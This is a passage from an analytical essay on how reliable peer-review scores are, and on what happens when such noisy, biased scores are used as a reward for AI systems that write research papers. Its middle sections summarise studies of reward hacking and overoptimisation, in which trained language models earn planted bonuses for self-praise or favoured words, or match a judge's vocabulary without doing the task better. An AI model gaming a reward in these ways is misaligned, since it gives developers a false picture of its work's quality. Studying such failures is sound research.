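This model splits the earlier model's reviewer noise into two parts, *b* and *e*. The paper's part, *f*, is still the same for every reviewer. The offset *b* is a reviewer's general habit of scoring high or low, and *e* is now only the reviewer's opinion of that particular paper. In the model, *f*, *b* and *e* each follow a bell curve whose variance is estimated from the data.

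| Part of the score | Variance | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common to all reviewers (*f*) | 1.28 | 45.9% |
| Reviewer's offset (*b*) | 0.24 | 8.6% |
| Reviewer's own opinion (*e*) | 1.27 | 45.5% |

Cortes and Lawrence found that the offset, a reviewer's tendency to score all papers high or low, was small. Organisers can subtract it when they know who reviewed what. The remaining variation in scores splits almost equally between differences in paper quality that reviewers agree on and each reviewer's own opinion, so they concluded that about half of the variation is subjective.

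They call *f* the paper's "objective quality", but the model only identifies what reviewers have in common, so *f* would also include any shared bias. They make a similar point with the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references, and would therefore agree perfectly but still be wrong.

The half-and-half split is probably too generous to the reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence note that the model implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50, close to the 0.55 they observed between committees. But this formula is for two individual reviewers. Averaging three reviewers cuts the variance from personal opinion to a third, so for two committees of three the model predicts

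1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / 3) = 0.75

The real committees agreed much less than that, and the standard error of 0.065 is too small to explain the gap. A correlation of 0.55 between committees of three implies a correlation of about 0.29 between single reviewers. Huang's equivalent for 2021 is 0.26 if a typical committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three. So the part of a single score that an independent committee would share was probably closer to 30% than to 50%.

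Discussion is one likely reason for the gap. If reviewers have adjusted their scores towards each other, a model fitted to those scores will treat the resulting agreement as a property of the paper. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker found in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) that, excluding withdrawn papers, the correlation between two reviewers of the same ICLR 2025 paper rose from 0.15 before the authors' response and the discussion to 0.33 afterwards. The correlation between the separate NeurIPS committees in 2021 rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 over the same stage. Discussion seems to bring its participants' scores closer to each other, but not much closer to those of a committee that held its own discussion. Estimates of reviewer noise based on final scores are therefore likely to be too low.

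### What the area chairs said

After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues took the 203 papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions and showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. They got feedback on 99 of these papers, but from both committees on only 18. In 48% of responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the respondent thought the other committee had been right.

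The area chairs' recommendations at the time support the same conclusion. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a category. If an acceptance that might move down counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a rejection that might move up counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance, the disagreement rate drops from 23.0% to 16.0%.

Not all the splits were close calls, because on 24 papers each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. In some cases the committees disagreed about how valuable the contribution was or how serious its limitations were. In others, one committee found a significant problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS had planned to accept any paper that either committee recommended, but it rejected four such papers because of fatal flaws.

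The 2014 model includes both missed flaws and differences in taste in *e*, although they are different things. Averaging scores makes sense when reviewers differ about how interesting a paper is, but it mostly hides decisive information that only one of them has. If one reviewer finds an error in the main proof and gives the paper a 3, and two others overlook it and give it a 7, the average is 5.7.

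### Co-authors disagree too

More careful reviewing might not remove most of the disagreement. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed NeurIPS authors shortly after the 2021 submission deadline and asked everyone with more than one submission to rank their papers by scientific contribution. When two people had written the same two papers and each ranked one above the other, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

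Authors disagreed with the conference at about the same rate. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard, or even impossible, because co-authors disagree even though they know the work as well as anyone.

I would not want to lean on the 32% too heavily, since co-authors are not neutral judges.

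Each author may favour the paper they led or worked on most. Two papers from the same group may also be closer in quality than two random submissions, and so harder to rank. About 36% of eligible authors answered the ranking question. Still, these disagreements did not come from strangers reading in a rush, which is a common explanation for disagreement among reviewers.

Authors were also poor at predicting whether their papers would be accepted. The median author gave their paper a 70% chance, even though the survey told them that NeurIPS had recently accepted about 21% of submissions. Among predictions above 35%, the predicted chance was unrelated to whether the paper was accepted. In 7% of comparisons between two of their own papers, authors gave the one they considered better a lower chance of acceptance.

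### Estimates for recent conferences

Huang describes the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of how a second committee would change a conference's decisions. Newer estimates rely on simulation. Huang used public scores for 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, separated each paper's contribution to its scores from reviewer noise, and simulated two committees for each paper that had received a decision. The two committees reached different decisions on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years.

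The true figure is probably somewhat higher. When Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per committee, it predicted disagreement on 21.9% of decided papers, but the actual figure was 26.6%. The simulation used scores from after discussion, so its committees shared some agreement that real ones would not. The main simulation also left out the area chairs' unpredictability, and adding it raised the prediction to 25.7%.

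Arbuzov and colleagues looked instead at first-round scores, which reviewers give before discussion, and found that agreement had fallen. Their simulated conference accepts the top 32% of papers by average score, so a rerun that picked the same number of papers at random would accept 32% of the original papers again.

| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Estimated correlation between two reviewers | Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again |
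| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56.4% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54.3% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52.4% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47.0% |

These correlations correct for the coarseness of the rating scale. Without the correction, they are 0.19 for 2025 and 0.16 for 2027, close to the 0.18 that Baumann and colleagues found for 2026.

From 2023 to 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, the variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as clear accepts became rarer and scores bunched around the acceptance threshold. Reviewers differed about as much as before, but their scores separated the papers less. The scores therefore don't support blaming overloaded, careless reviewers for the lower agreement. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether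 submissions had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give high scores.

The drop in 2027 came mainly from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper. ICLR moved from six rating levels to four, and papers had an average of 3.09 reviews when the data were collected, early in the discussion period. The average was 4.1 in 2025, according to *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026). In the simulation, these two changes did much more damage to the accepted list than the rise in reviewer noise. With three reviews per paper and four rating levels, 21% of papers tied at the cutoff.

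The simulations model a conference that decides on first-round scores alone, which ICLR doesn't do. They are therefore good evidence about the information in the scores but weaker evidence about ICLR's decisions.

### Journals and grant panels

Low agreement also occurs outside machine learning. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 journal manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, meaning that differences between manuscripts explained about a third of the variation in ratings. Larger studies tended to find lower values. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found a single-reviewer reliability of only 0.17 across 2,264 manuscripts.

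Studies of journals often report Cohen's kappa, the share of the disagreement expected by chance that reviewers avoid. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Bornmann and colleagues found an average of 0.17. The 2021 NeurIPS committees had a kappa of about 0.35, but they had the advantage of combining the judgments of several reviewers and an area chair.

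As at NeurIPS, how well reviewers appear to agree can depend on the measure. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Baethge, Franklin and Mertens, 2013) reports that 74.3% of pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to reject a manuscript. However, the reviewers recommended rejection only 19% of the time, so two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 69% of manuscripts.

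Grant reviewers agree to a similar degree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?*. The reliability of the reviewers' average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, close to the correlation between NeurIPS committees. Earlier studies they cite put the reliability of a single grant reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37. At those levels, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application for the reliability of their average score to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Arbuzov and colleagues mention a closer parallel to the NeurIPS experiments, a 1997 study of 248 proposals that went to two agencies. The agencies' scores correlated at 0.592.

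Hesselberg and colleagues also found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. This agrees with the small offset in the 2014 model. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers is worth doing, but it leaves most of the disagreement.

One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement among reviewers of proposals for a European research programme and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. When all the proposals are good, reviewers can more easily give similar scores, but those scores are less useful for telling the proposals apart. Several studies that found low reliability had the same problem because they covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports higher reliability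 across the full range. Agreement therefore depends on the set of papers as well as the reviewers, and a figure measured on a whole conference may be too high for a set of similar drafts from one AI system.

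## What happens when a noisy and biased score is maximised

The consistency experiments measure how closely two committees' scores agree, but they can't show why. Both committees may have recognised good research, or both may have liked the same polished writing. A developer who uses the score as a reward needs to know which, because training will increase anything that raises the score.

### Merit, shared taste and noise

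Suppose that *k* reviewers score a paper and that the organisers have already corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers. Measured from the score of an average paper, the mean score is

mean score = *m* + *s* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₖ) / *k*

Here *m* is the paper's merit, *s* is the shared bias for or against it, and each *e* is one reviewer's noise. The part common to all reviewers, *f* in the 2014 model, is *m* + *s*.

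With the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated, the share of the mean score's variance that comes from *f* is

reliability = 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / *k*)

The reliability is about 0.50 for one reviewer, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. The formula depends on the variance of *f* but not on how *f* divides into merit and taste, so the reliability would be the same even if reviewers shared nothing except a bias.

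### Selecting the best of 100 drafts

Suppose a system writes 100 drafts that vary as much as the 2014 submissions did, has three people review each one, and keeps the draft with the highest mean score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the mean scores have a standard deviation of √(1.28 + 1.27 / 3), or 1.31 points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft scores about 3.3 points above an average draft.

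Some of those 3.3 points are luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a rule for separating them: when a score is the sum of independent, normally distributed parts, selection raises each part in proportion to its variance. Three quarters of the points, about 2.5, therefore come from the part of the score common to all reviewers, and a new committee would be expected to give them too. The other 0.8 would vanish on a second review.

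Nobody knows how the common part divides into merit and taste. If three quarters of its variance is merit and one quarter is taste, the winner's advantage breaks down as follows.

| Reviewers per draft | Winner's score above average | Merit | Shared taste | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.51 | 0.50 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 3.27 | 1.84 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
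| Unlimited | 2.84 | 2.13 | 0.71 | 0 |

With three reviewers, a little over half of the apparent gain is merit. Adding reviewers lowers the winning score but improves the winning paper, because noise has less influence on the choice. It also increases the gain in how well the winner fits reviewers' taste, by the same proportion as the gain in merit.

These numbers are probably optimistic. The real committees' scores correlated at 0.55, not 0.75, and at that level only about 1.8 of the 3.3 points would be common, including 1.35 from merit. Drafts from one system are also likely to be more alike than submissions from a whole field. If the variance of their common part were a quarter as large, with the same reviewer noise, the best-scoring of 100 drafts would score 2.2 points above average, 1.2 of them from luck. Merit still goes up in every version of the example. If noise and a fixed amount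 of taste were the only problems, maximising review scores would be inefficient but worthwhile.

### When presentation is cheaper to change than merit

The three-to-one split describes how papers by human authors might differ. A system under training can change its papers in ways those authors didn't, and some changes are much easier than others. Rewriting an introduction takes a language model seconds, while a better experiment may require a good idea and days of computing.

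Suppose that raising merit by *x* points costs *a* · *x*² of some limited resource, such as training time, and that raising shared taste by *y* points costs *c* · *y*². (The squares mean that each further point costs more than the last.) The largest total gain for a given budget then has

*x* / *y* = *c* / *a*

If taste is a quarter as hard to raise as merit, four fifths of the gain will be taste. A rise of 2.5 points in the common part would then contain 0.5 points of merit. The split between merit and taste among human papers predicts nearly 1.9, but that split doesn't appear in the formula. Best-of-*n* selection follows the same rule, with the variances of merit and taste among the system's own drafts in place of 1/*a* and 1/*c*. If the drafts differ mainly in their writing, selection will mostly improve the writing.

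Merit can even be so hard to improve that none of the gain in score comes from it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a product in which an automatic search for better prompts raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at its job of identifying defects.

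Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They too write a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Because nobody can observe a judge's natural biases separately, they added their own, a fixed bonus for answers with a chosen feature, and trained a small language model on the total. In six of eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to collect the bonus while the original score levelled off or fell. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before this training. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

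The model began to exploit a bonus for particular words after 116 training steps on one task and 91 on the other, but a bonus for self-praise only after 478 and 460. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones, whereas self-praise had been more common in bad ones. Training towards good answers therefore kept the words in use and discouraged self-praise. How easily the model could produce a feature also mattered. When asked directly, it produced the words every time but a rigid output format only 66% of the time, and its use of that format grew more slowly once it had found the bonus. This evidence comes from six runs of one small model, on tasks very different from writing research papers. If it carries over to peer review, the biases to worry about most are preferences for things that good papers tend to have and that a language model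 can produce easily.

### Consistency without correctness

Averaging more reviews, or training a reward model that smooths out individual opinions, removes the noise *e* but leaves the bias *s*. If the reward came from Cortes and Lawrence's two reference-counting committees, a developer who judged it by its consistency would find it perfect, but a system could raise its score just by adding references.

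The reward in that example is easy to exploit partly because it has no noise. Suppose that padding the reference list adds 0.3 points to the average reviewer's score, and that separate reviewers score the same draft with and without the padding. At the 2014 noise level, the padded version wins about 57% of the time with one reviewer per version and 63% with three. A reward model that gave exactly the average reviewer's score would score it higher every time. Less noise makes both the padding and a real improvement worth 0.3 points easier to learn, so whether greater consistency helps on balance depends on which of the two the system can produce more easily. Noise gives little protection in any case, because a 57% win rate is enough for the system to learn the padding over thousands of comparisons.

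*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for averages of reward models. As the number of models grows, a system trained on their average score approaches the one that training on their expected score would produce. That is the system the developer wanted if the models' errors cancel out, but if the models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the result closer to a system trained on that bias.

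Averaging several reward models often doesn't cancel their errors, because the models can share them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task that were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Models that started from different pretraining runs still gave the top score to different candidates from the same 16 more than half the time, so averaging five of them gave a better reward than any one alone. But averaging didn't correct mistakes that all five made. Systems trained on the averages wrote summaries that were too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy.

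The same problem limits panels of automated reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *k* judges whose errors have correlation φ are worth

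*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · φ)

independent ones, which gives 2.2 for this panel and a limit of 2.6 however many similar models join it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel got 72.0% right and its best member 71.8%. Kohli could count the shared errors because there was an answer to compare with. For most research papers there isn't one, and a shared error looks the same as a confident, unanimous review.

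Some inconsistency may be useful. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a conference is going to make errors anyway, varied ones may be better, because they don't shut out the same kind of paper every time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. An AI judge marked answers against a list of criteria, and the reward at each step left out a random part of the list. This narrowed the gap between the training judge and a stronger one, and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

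### Reward-model overoptimisation

In the examples so far, more selection has never made the chosen draft worse, but it can when some drafts score high for a bad reason. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system produces one of three outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4, but it triggers a spurious part of the reward and so gets the highest reward. The reward is usually a decent guide, because it ranks the 0.9 above the 0.6 and the third output rarely comes up. Best-of-*n* selection with these numbers gives the following results.

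| Drafts | Chance that the bad output wins | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Quality rises and then falls while the reward keeps going up. This is overoptimisation, and Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Human judgments were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled pairs of outputs, they trained smaller reward models on the labels, and they then optimised against the small models and watched the large one's score. For best-of-*n* selection, that score followed

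*R* = *d* · (α − β · *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from what the system normally produces. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. True quality peaks at *d* = α / 2β, and at twice that distance all of the gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithm in place of the last *d*. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

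Noise can't explain the decline, since under the rule for normal distributions true quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to outputs unlike any that the reward model had seen in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

Those experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that, like CycleResearcher's, train directly on preferred and rejected outputs. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The decline is not inevitable, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking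 in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, stronger best-of-*n* selection either helps throughout, hurts throughout or switches once between the two.

More training data for the reward model raises the achievable gain, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gain in true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 5,000 comparisons to 500,000 would raise that limit by only about a quarter. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this well, even when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. They compare the process to picking the best of many draws from a bell curve using noisy feedback, much like the best-of-100 example above.

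In both sets of experiments, however, the model that defined true quality also produced the labels. The experiments therefore measure the gap between a reward model and its labellers, like the gap between the 7.02 that CycleReviewer gave CycleResearcher's selected papers and the 4.8 that experts gave them. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments don't cover a second gap, between what labellers choose and what people want. For review scores, this second gap is *s*, and collecting more reviews doesn't close it.

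Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the two gaps separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge awarding credit for each item on a checklist. Three stronger models checked the judge's work. During training, the share of newly earned medical credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. A better judge therefore closed much of the first gap.

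It did less for the second. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the checklist's weight was on things an answer should include, and under 9% was on things it should avoid, such as errors. The evidence is correlational, and the final verdict came from language models, not people. The result still shows how a judge can apply the criteria correctly and reward worse work if the criteria leave out something that matters.

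### When maximising a noisy score is harmless

An error that is the same for every draft, like an automated reviewer's general leniency, doesn't change which draft scores highest. For the same reason, a shared preference for fashionable topics doesn't matter if all the drafts are on the same topic.

Noise that differs between drafts is fairly harmless too, as long as it is independent of their content and extreme errors are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such light-tailed errors, loosening the limits on optimisation can raise true quality without bound. With heavy-tailed errors, where a few are enormous, a system can reach an arbitrarily high reward and be no better than before training. The reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed. A ten-point scale also caps the error in any one human score, but many reward models have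 no such cap on their output. In a smaller test, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that random noise in the reward hardly affected a method that limits the size of the reward. The method's true score went from 3.33 to 3.31 in one setting and stayed at 3.40 in the other.

Random errors in reviews can become a consistent bias when a reward model is trained on them. Two new reviewers will make new mistakes about a draft, but a trained reward model makes the same mistake every time. If the few training papers with unusual notation happened to get harsh reviewers, the model may learn to mark down unusual notation, and a system trained on its scores can learn to avoid using it. Errors that match a system's existing habits are especially easy to exploit. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model received 149% more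 reward on average when the answer key contained wrong answers of the kind it already tended to give than when the key was correct.

Selecting from only a few drafts, with fresh human reviewers, avoids most of these problems. In the bell-curve example with three reviewers, the best of four drafts would be about 0.76 points better in merit than an average one, which is roughly 40% of the gain from 100 drafts. If 2% of drafts had a flaw that always got them selected, the chosen draft would have that flaw 8% of the time with four drafts, compared with 87% with 100.

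## Review as a pass-or-fail gate rather than a ranking of quality

Looking back on NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence conclude that its reviewing was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". If so, a review score works mainly as a gate that keeps weak papers out, and the ranking of the papers that pass is not a reliable guide to their relative quality. The best-of-100 example instead assumed that a rise from 3 to 5 reflects as much added merit as a rise from 7 to 9.

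The basic results of the consistency experiments can't show whether review works better as a pass-or-fail gate than as a ranking. Rejections were more consistent than acceptances mainly because most papers get rejected. Compared with chance, the committees agreed about equally well on both, as any two committees with the same acceptance rate must. Better evidence comes from what happened to the papers later and from how agreement changes when the acceptance cutoff moves.

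### Citations of the 2014 papers seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for all 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014. They also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers by title and contact author, and found 680. They used the logarithm of each count because a few papers receive most of the citations. Among accepted papers, the correlation between the average overall score and citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049. Among the rejected papers it was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

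Cortes and Lawrence describe the first result as no correlation, but a true value as high as 0.15 would also fit their data. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) had much larger samples of accepted papers in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*. They left out papers with no citations and used the logarithm of citations per month.

| Papers | Number | Correlation between score and citations |
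| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected | 680 | 0.22 |
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 414 | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2021, accepted | 2,285 | 0.09 |
| NeurIPS 2022, accepted | 2,553 | 0.09 |
| NeurIPS 2023, accepted | 2,963 | 0.10 |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 4,920 | 0.15 |

With thousands of papers, even a correlation of 0.09 is clearly above zero, so reviewers seem to rank accepted papers slightly better than chance, at least by this measure.

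The 0.22 for rejected papers may partly reflect where they were published later. Of the 680 papers, 427 later appeared at other venues, including large conferences such as AAAI and ICML, and most of the rest remained preprints. A paper that narrowly missed NeurIPS probably had a better chance at the next conference, and publication there would have brought it readers. But the search missed 584 papers, and if many of them disappeared because they were weak, the 0.22 is too low.

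Rejected ICLR papers show a similar pattern. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Fan Huang, 2026) compares borderline rejections, which scored within half a point of the year's median accepted paper, with clear rejections. The median borderline rejection had about 9 citations and the median clear rejection about 5. The venues where these papers were later published could explain part of this gap too.

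### How much does restriction of range explain?

A correlation shrinks when we look only at the top of a scale, an effect called restriction of range. Height helps in basketball, but it predicts much less about who plays best among professionals, who are nearly all tall. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives the example of a test Thorndike developed to screen trainee pilots. Its scores correlated with success in training at 0.64 among all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%.

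For data that follow a bell curve, the size of the effect has a formula. Let *r* be the correlation across everyone, and let *u* be the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread across everyone. The correlation within the selected group is then

*r*′ = *r* · *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² · *u*²)

For the pilots, *u* is about 0.43 and the formula gives 0.34, so Thorndike's case is more dramatic than a typical one.

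NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2014. If it had chosen them strictly by score, the spread of scores among accepted papers would have been 0.49 of the full spread, and among rejected papers 0.73. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply 0.29 across all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. Restriction of range therefore explains a fall from 0.22 to 0.15, about two fifths of the actual fall to 0.05. The remaining gap is a little under two standard errors, so it may be partly due to chance. The later ICLR correlation of 0.15 is about what restriction of range alone would produce, but the NeurIPS correlations from 2021 to 2023 are lower.

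These estimates are rough because NeurIPS didn't accept papers strictly by score, and the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence found probably leave out many of the weakest. Both factors would make the difference in spread smaller, so restriction may explain somewhat less than two fifths.

Cortes and Lawrence kept accepted and rejected papers separate because acceptance itself probably raises citations, by getting a paper published sooner and in front of more readers. Pooling the two groups would avoid the restriction, and the pooled correlation in 2014 looks strong, but this effect of acceptance may account for part of it.

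Two other numbers on the 2014 form did better than the overall score on the same accepted papers. Reviewers marked whether a paper might have a major impact, and this had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Their confidence in their own reviews, which was supposed to describe the reviewer and not the paper, had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations. So the accepted papers did differ in ways that reviewers could partly detect, but the overall score mostly missed them. (NeurIPS had not selected papers directly on either of these numbers, so restriction probably affected them less.)

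Restriction of range lowers the correlation but not the slope, the average change in citations per point of score, and this difference is important for a reward. If restriction were the whole explanation, an extra point would go with the same average increase in citations at high scores as at low ones. Dividing each 2014 correlation by the spread of scores in its group gives a slope about a third as steep for accepted papers as for rejected ones, assuming that citations varied equally in both groups. This estimate is so uncertain that the true slope among accepted papers could be zero or as steep as among rejected ones.

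### Stricter cutoffs at NeurIPS 2021

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested the top of the scale without using citations, by asking how much the two 2021 committees would have agreed if the conference had been more or less selective. For the intermediate cutoffs, they used the area chairs' notes on which decisions could move up or down.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement on chance |
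| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All accepted papers except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual acceptances plus rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

One committee chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, with only three in common. (Beygelzimer and colleagues put the disagreement at 5.8% of all papers, but their table implies 48 of 882, or 5.4%, which is the figure that fits an 8% improvement.)

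The committees' choices were somewhat less random than the 8% suggests. They had three papers in common, nearly four times as many as chance alone would have produced. Part of the fall from 35% to 8% also comes from the stricter cutoff. If the committees' average scores followed a bell curve with the observed correlation of 0.586, and each committee took its top 3.1%, about a quarter of one committee's choices, or roughly seven papers, would also be on the other's list. That would be an improvement on chance of about 23%.

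The committees did worse than that, though with so few papers the shortfall could be luck. Organisers also choose orals and spotlights partly on factors other than scores, such as interest to a broad audience. The result is good evidence that the papers one committee considers its very best won't reliably be another's, but weaker evidence that reviewers can't judge quality at the top of the scale.

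Arbuzov and colleagues show that peer review can act as a gate even when reviewers are no better at judging weak papers than strong ones. Their simulation of ICLR 2027 applies the same noise level to every paper and defines a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers agree on. The weakest papers usually fail because they are far below the cutoff. A paper in the top tenth is rejected one time in four, compared with one in eight in the simulation of 2023, and 22% of accepted papers come from the bottom half. For about six papers in ten, those between the 38th and 99th percentiles of quality, the expected score differs from the cutoff by less than the typical scatter in scores, so the gate does not sort them reliably.

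### Whether citations are a fair test

Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the centre that manages most grant review for the US National Institutes of Health, argue that citations alone are not a valid measure of scientific impact. They write that scientists often cite a paper because it helps persuade readers, and that striking positive results get more citations than equally relevant studies that found little. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence add that citation counts don't measure a paper's use in industry and public policy.

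The 2014 review form also distinguished quality from impact. One of its examples was a technically strong paper unlikely to lead to much further research. A reviewer who gave such a paper an 8 was following the instructions, even if nobody ever cited it.

This objection is strong, but it applies to both halves of the claim. If citations are too poor a measure to show that reviewers fail to rank good papers, they also can't show that reviewers spot weak ones. The disagreement over orals and spotlights doesn't depend on citations.

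Fan Huang used a different measure, disruptiveness, which estimates how far the work that follows a paper departs from the work that paper built on. Among 8,586 accepted ICLR papers, the correlation between average score and disruptiveness was −0.003. Accepted and rejected papers also had almost the same average disruptiveness, so even the accept-or-reject decision barely distinguished papers by this measure. But the measure is calculated from citations between ICLR papers, and it ranks some celebrated papers low, including an ICLR best-paper winner at the 26th percentile. Huang cautiously suggests that conferences select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit, and that papers with these qualities don't necessarily change a field's direction.

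### Manuscripts that journals rejected

Kyle Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62 of them, and 757 of the rejected manuscripts were published elsewhere. On average, the accepted papers were cited more than the rejected ones, and papers rejected after review were cited more than those editors rejected without review. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers.

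The last finding is weaker evidence against the journals than it seems. The accepted papers made up only 7.6% of those eventually published, so a random draw of 14 would have had about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. The journals apparently weren't especially good at identifying the biggest successes, but the result doesn't show that they were biased against them. Editors also rejected 12 of the 14 before peer review, so those cases provide little evidence about review scores.

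Other journals were better at keeping out papers that would attract few citations. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers published in *JASSS*, a journal of social simulation, averaged 34.4 citations, while those *JASSS* rejected and other journals later published averaged 13.7. In *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, accepted papers averaged 8.1 citations over three years, compared with 5.2 for all submissions.

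A journal's readership could explain part of these gaps. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* largely avoids this problem by comparing previously rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts received on average 40.3% as many citations as the journal's median paper, and they fell below that median for 93% of journals. This is probably the best evidence here that rejection is informative, although rejection combines the judgment of editors and reviewers.

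### Do NIH scores predict what a grant will produce?

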